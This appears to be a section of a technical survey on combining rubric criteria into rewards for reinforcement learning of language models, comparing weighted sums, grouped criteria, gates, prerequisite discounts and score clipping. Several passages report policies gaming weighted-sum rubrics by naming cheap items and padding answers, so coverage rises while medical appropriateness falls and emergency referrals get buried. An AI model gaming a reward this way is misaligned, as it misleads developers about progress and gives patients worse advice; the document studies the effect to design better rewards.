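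Asking people to choose between whole models would test fixed weights more directly. A developer could take the three models that Wu and colleagues trained with different relevance weights and show readers a sample of answers from each. If the same readers chose the model with short answers for simple factual questions and the one with long answers for ambiguous questions, none of the three relevance weights would suit them for both kinds of question.

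## Training experiments on combining rubric criteria

Most of the experiments above combined two to four scores, but a rubric can contain 30 criteria, and the aggregation rule must turn all the verdicts into one reward. A language model trained on this reward can fail one criterion and earn the points back on others, which decision analysts call compensation. In 2026, several groups measured the effects of compensation in training and tested rules that limit it.

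### Separate verdicts or one overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, named the two usual methods of combining criteria. In explicit aggregation, a judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts, much as in HealthBench. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall score, for example from 1 to 10.

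Explicit aggregation gives each criterion a fixed weight, regardless of what else the response contains, so it relies on the independence conditions for a weighted sum. Implicit aggregation doesn't need these conditions, because the judge can penalize the same omission heavily in one response and lightly in another. However, no formula shows how the judge trades one criterion off against another.

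### More criteria met, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests explicit aggregation on medical questions. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on questions that each had their own rubric, usually of 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured two qualities on questions from HealthBench:

- Coverage is the score on criteria written for the particular question, the same kind of criteria as in training.
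- Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training. One of these checks that a response doesn't bury an emergency referral in other text.

The table gives averages over three training runs. The text below explains the versions in the lower rows.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
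| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

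Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness happened within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum gave a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for this prompt. One criterion requires an emergency referral that isn't too wordy or indirect.

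The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both qualities. It scored 0.62 for agreement with a large set of physicians' labels, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but did noticeably worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Appropriateness also fell after training when two other models judged it, from 33.7 to 14.4 with one and from 78.0 to 69.8 with the other. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

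Two judge models also compared pairs of responses without a rubric. In pairs with a clear winner, one judge chose the untrained model's response 66% of the time and the other chose it 94% of the time.

### Why a sum rewards the cheapest criteria

With a weighted sum, the expected reward is:

expected reward = share₁ × p₁ + share₂ × p₂ + … + shareₙ × pₙ

Each share is a criterion's fraction of the total weight, and each p is the probability that the response meets that criterion. Suppose that "sends the patient to hospital when necessary" and "mentions drinking fluids" each have 5% of the weight. A model can easily learn to mention fluids every time, which adds 4 points out of 100 if it previously did so in 20% of responses. Making the right decision about hospital takes clinical reasoning, and improving from 50% to 60% adds only half a point.

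*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this explanation without training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured the change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
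| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the reward about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. A response that dropped this advice and named one more item would gain about 6 points if the two effects are additive.

### Length, weights and the KL penalty

Training on the sum made answers almost four times as long, but their length does not seem to explain the appropriateness score. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1.

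A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the model from changing. Appropriateness was still only 27.9 with β at 0.01. It reached 49.3 when β was 0.04, but answers shrank to 4,100 characters and coverage ended less than 2 points above the untrained model's.

The researchers also tried to improve the weights. They tripled the weight of criteria marked as critical, gave no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were equal, these changes raised the critical criteria's share of the total weight from 13.5% to about 38%. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3.

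This is strong evidence against moderate reweighting, but it doesn't rule out much larger weights. A weight larger than all the others combined would make the hospital decision outweigh any combination of the other criteria, though few people would want that for every criterion marked as critical.

The training data don't seem to be the cause of the problem either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate sample responses from the dataset that supplied the medical questions, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. The dataset's creators had picked each sample as the best of six by rubric score, so a rubric can apparently be good enough for choosing among a few responses and still be a poor target for reinforcement learning. The samples may also have come from a stronger model, which would make imitation look better.

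### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers next sorted each question's criteria into two to five groups without changing the wording. A response earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. This raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovered about a third of the drop from the untrained model's score.

With grouping, the model gains little from meeting isolated criteria and a lot from completing a group. Suppose a group contains four criteria that together have 40% of the weight, and the chance of meeting each is independent of the others. With a weighted sum, each extra percentage point in the chance of meeting one criterion adds 0.1 points to the expected reward. With grouping, the model earns the 40% only if it meets all four criteria, so the same increase adds 0.05 points if the model meets each of the other three half the time, and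 0.29 points if it meets each of them 90% of the time.

ProRubric, the paper's own method, has a language model rewrite each group of criteria as a short description, which the judge gives a single verdict on. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the whole group fail. Appropriateness was 36.8 with the failure clauses and 34.5 without them. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3), so an all-or-nothing rule isn't essential.

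In terms of the theorems, grouping drops the assumption of preferential independence within each group, because meeting a criterion adds value only if the response also meets the rest of its group. The group scores are still added together, so the formula needs additive independence between groups, and a response can make up for failing one group by meeting another.

A published example from ProRubric illustrates the risks of grouping criteria. Someone reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four groups. A response that sends the person to hospital but omits advice not to eat or drink scores zero for the group on recognising an emergency, the same as a response that calls the injuries harmless. Grouping also doesn't remove the effects of having more criteria on one objective than on another, because each group's weight is the sum of its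 original criteria's weights. Explaining possible causes therefore counts twice as much as recognising the emergency (118 points against 59).

### Why ProRubric stays below the untrained model

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model gives short, cautious answers that meet few of the detailed criteria, so someone who values completeness might prefer ProRubric. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, chose the untrained model's in 80%.

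*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. The single-group version casts doubt on this explanation, because it has no such sum but reached only 36.9. Its reward was also sparse. In about two thirds of the sets of eight responses that GRPO compares, all eight got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them. This sparsity may explain the version's lower coverage.

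A missing attribute probably accounts for part of the gap. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric for whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. This criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without any loss of coverage.

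Adding this criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping the old criteria did. The researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to exclude it from the comparison, but a decision analyst would ask why the original rubrics lacked this objective.

Compensation does less harm outside medicine. On a general measure of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four fields, but on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, it scored 61.1 and the sum scored 62.9. ResearchQA answers should cover many points, so extra material is often useful.

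### Essential criteria as gates

Another way to limit compensation is to divide the criteria into essential and additional ones and give no reward when the response fails an essential one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use this method to train a model that answers questions about images. They scale every criterion score to between 0 and 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum.

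The additional criteria count only when a response meets the essential ones. This rule is a veto, and it gives up preferential independence between the two kinds of criteria. Among responses that meet the essential criteria, the additional criteria still add up, which is a form of conditional additive independence.

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for training on a check of the final answer. Besides the gate, the full method used detailed rubrics, new checking procedures and a specially trained judge, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

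Gates can make rewards sparse too, because a model that fails the essential criteria in every attempt always gets zero. They also depend on a reliable pass mark. Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each set of responses before applying the gate, which can turn a small difference in scores into a reward of zero. Suppose one response scores 0.95 on two essential criteria, another scores 0.99 on both, and all these scores are above the threshold used in rescaling. The rescaled scores are 0.5 and 1, so the first response counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria and gets zero.

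### Discounts for unmet prerequisites

A softer rule reduces the credit for one criterion when the response fails another that the first depends on. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric. For example, a response should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

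For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is:

adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the score for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies at all. For example, if factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite for using evidence, and a response scores 0.9 for evidence but 0.1 for accuracy, its evidence score falls to 0.25. The formula then adds up the adjusted scores with the usual weights.

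This brings back the multiplicative utility function. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6, evidence has a weight of 0.4, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite for evidence. If a stands for accuracy and b for evidence, the total is:

u = 0.6a + 0.08b + 0.32ab

The last term makes accuracy and evidence complements, so the rule violates additive independence. It still satisfies utility independence because evidence always has some value. If the rubric also contains an unrelated criterion with a smaller weight, evidence may count for more than that criterion when the facts are right and for less when they are wrong. In that case, the rule also violates mutual preferential independence.

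Lv and colleagues trained two models with three different rules. The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph, no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Same graph, discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates did worse than the plain sum here, probably because judges make mistakes and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels all the credit that depends on it. If a judge correctly recognises each met criterion 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recognises all four met criteria in a chain only 66% of the time. ProRubric partly avoids this problem because its judge gives one verdict for the whole group.

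The discounts also remove some credit that a response deserves. In 300 human-labelled cases, they kept 65% of the credit when the prerequisite held, compared with 23% for strict gates. The rule depends on a good graph. On the medical benchmark, it scored 62.9 with the real graph and 55.8 with a graph of random connections, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7.

These benchmarks score responses by adding up rubric criteria, much like the coverage score that rose while medical answers got worse. However, people also compared 250 pairs of responses without knowing which rule had produced each one, and they preferred the response from training with discounts in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, so this isn't evidence that experts would find the answers more correct.

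Such a graph can't represent criteria that substitute for each other, like a source and a derivation for the same claim, because a failed prerequisite can only reduce the credit for another criterion.

### Weights that depend on the judge's confidence

When the judge gives continuous scores, even a plain weighted sum can give criteria different weights from the ones the developer chose. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, ask a judge whether a response meets a criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A score of 10 means the judge is almost certain to answer "Yes", and −10 means the same for "No".

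They define a criterion's reward gain as the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and for those that don't. The criterion's real influence on the reward is then:

effective weight = nominal weight × reward gain

A developer might give safe dosing a weight of 3 and a friendly tone a weight of 1. If doses are hard for the judge to check, the gap might be 5 for dosing and 25 for tone. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives effective weights of 15 and 25, so tone counts for more than dosing. With one small judge, Mistral-7B, the gaps averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

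Fan and colleagues tried the natural remedy of rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap. They did this with the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They then measured how often the total reward put a whole set of responses in the correct order, defined by the number of criteria each one met. Rescaling lowered this rate from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another with longer rubrics. The rate also fell on both datasets with a stronger judge.

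Noise accounts for part of this result. Scores vary even among responses that all meet a criterion, and dividing by a small gap magnifies that variation. Suppose criterion A has a gap of 20, criterion B has a gap of 2, and the scores on both have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often the errors cause a response that meets neither criterion to score higher than a response that meets one.

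| Criterion met by the better response | Wrong order with raw scores | Wrong order with equal gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Almost never | 24% |
| B only | 31% | 24% |

Equalising the gaps improves results slightly on B but worsens them much more on A, because the errors on B become ten times as large relative to A's gap. A small gap often means that the judge can't assess the criterion well, and giving the criterion more weight doesn't make the judge's scores more accurate.

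Unequal gaps can still cause serious errors when the worse response meets the criteria with large gaps. Unequal gaps help when the better response meets those criteria. With Mistral-7B, raw scores ranked 86.44% of pairs correctly in the first case and 99.00% in the second.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues address this problem by limiting how much any one score can count. They split all the scores for a set of responses into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. They then use the two medians as lower and upper limits, and move any score outside this range to the nearest limit.

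Suppose one response meets criteria B and C, another meets only A, and the judge is much more confident about A.

| Response | A | B | C | Sum of raw scores | Sum after clipping to between −4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets B and C | −13 | 4 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Meets only A | 13 | −4 | −4 | 5 | −4 |

Clipping ranks the response that meets two criteria above the other. If criterion A were the hospital referral, a physician might prefer the other response, but the developer should express that preference through the weight on A instead of relying on the judge's confidence.

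With Mistral-7B as the judge, clipping raised the share of correctly ordered sets from 75.30% to 77.22% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 16.11% on the other. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, clipping raised the share from 84.89% to 85.37% and from 36.99% to 42.12%. Switching to the stronger judge helped more than clipping on both datasets.

Clipping had a clearer effect in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks and scored its output with the judge model from the WritingBench benchmark. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

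A sum of clipped scores still relies on the independence conditions for a weighted sum, but the trade-off between criteria can change from one set of responses to another, because the clipping limits depend on the other candidates. If a third response in the example scores 14 on every criterion, the limits become −4 and 14. The first two responses then total 4 and 5, and the one that meets only A moves ahead of the other, although neither response has changed.
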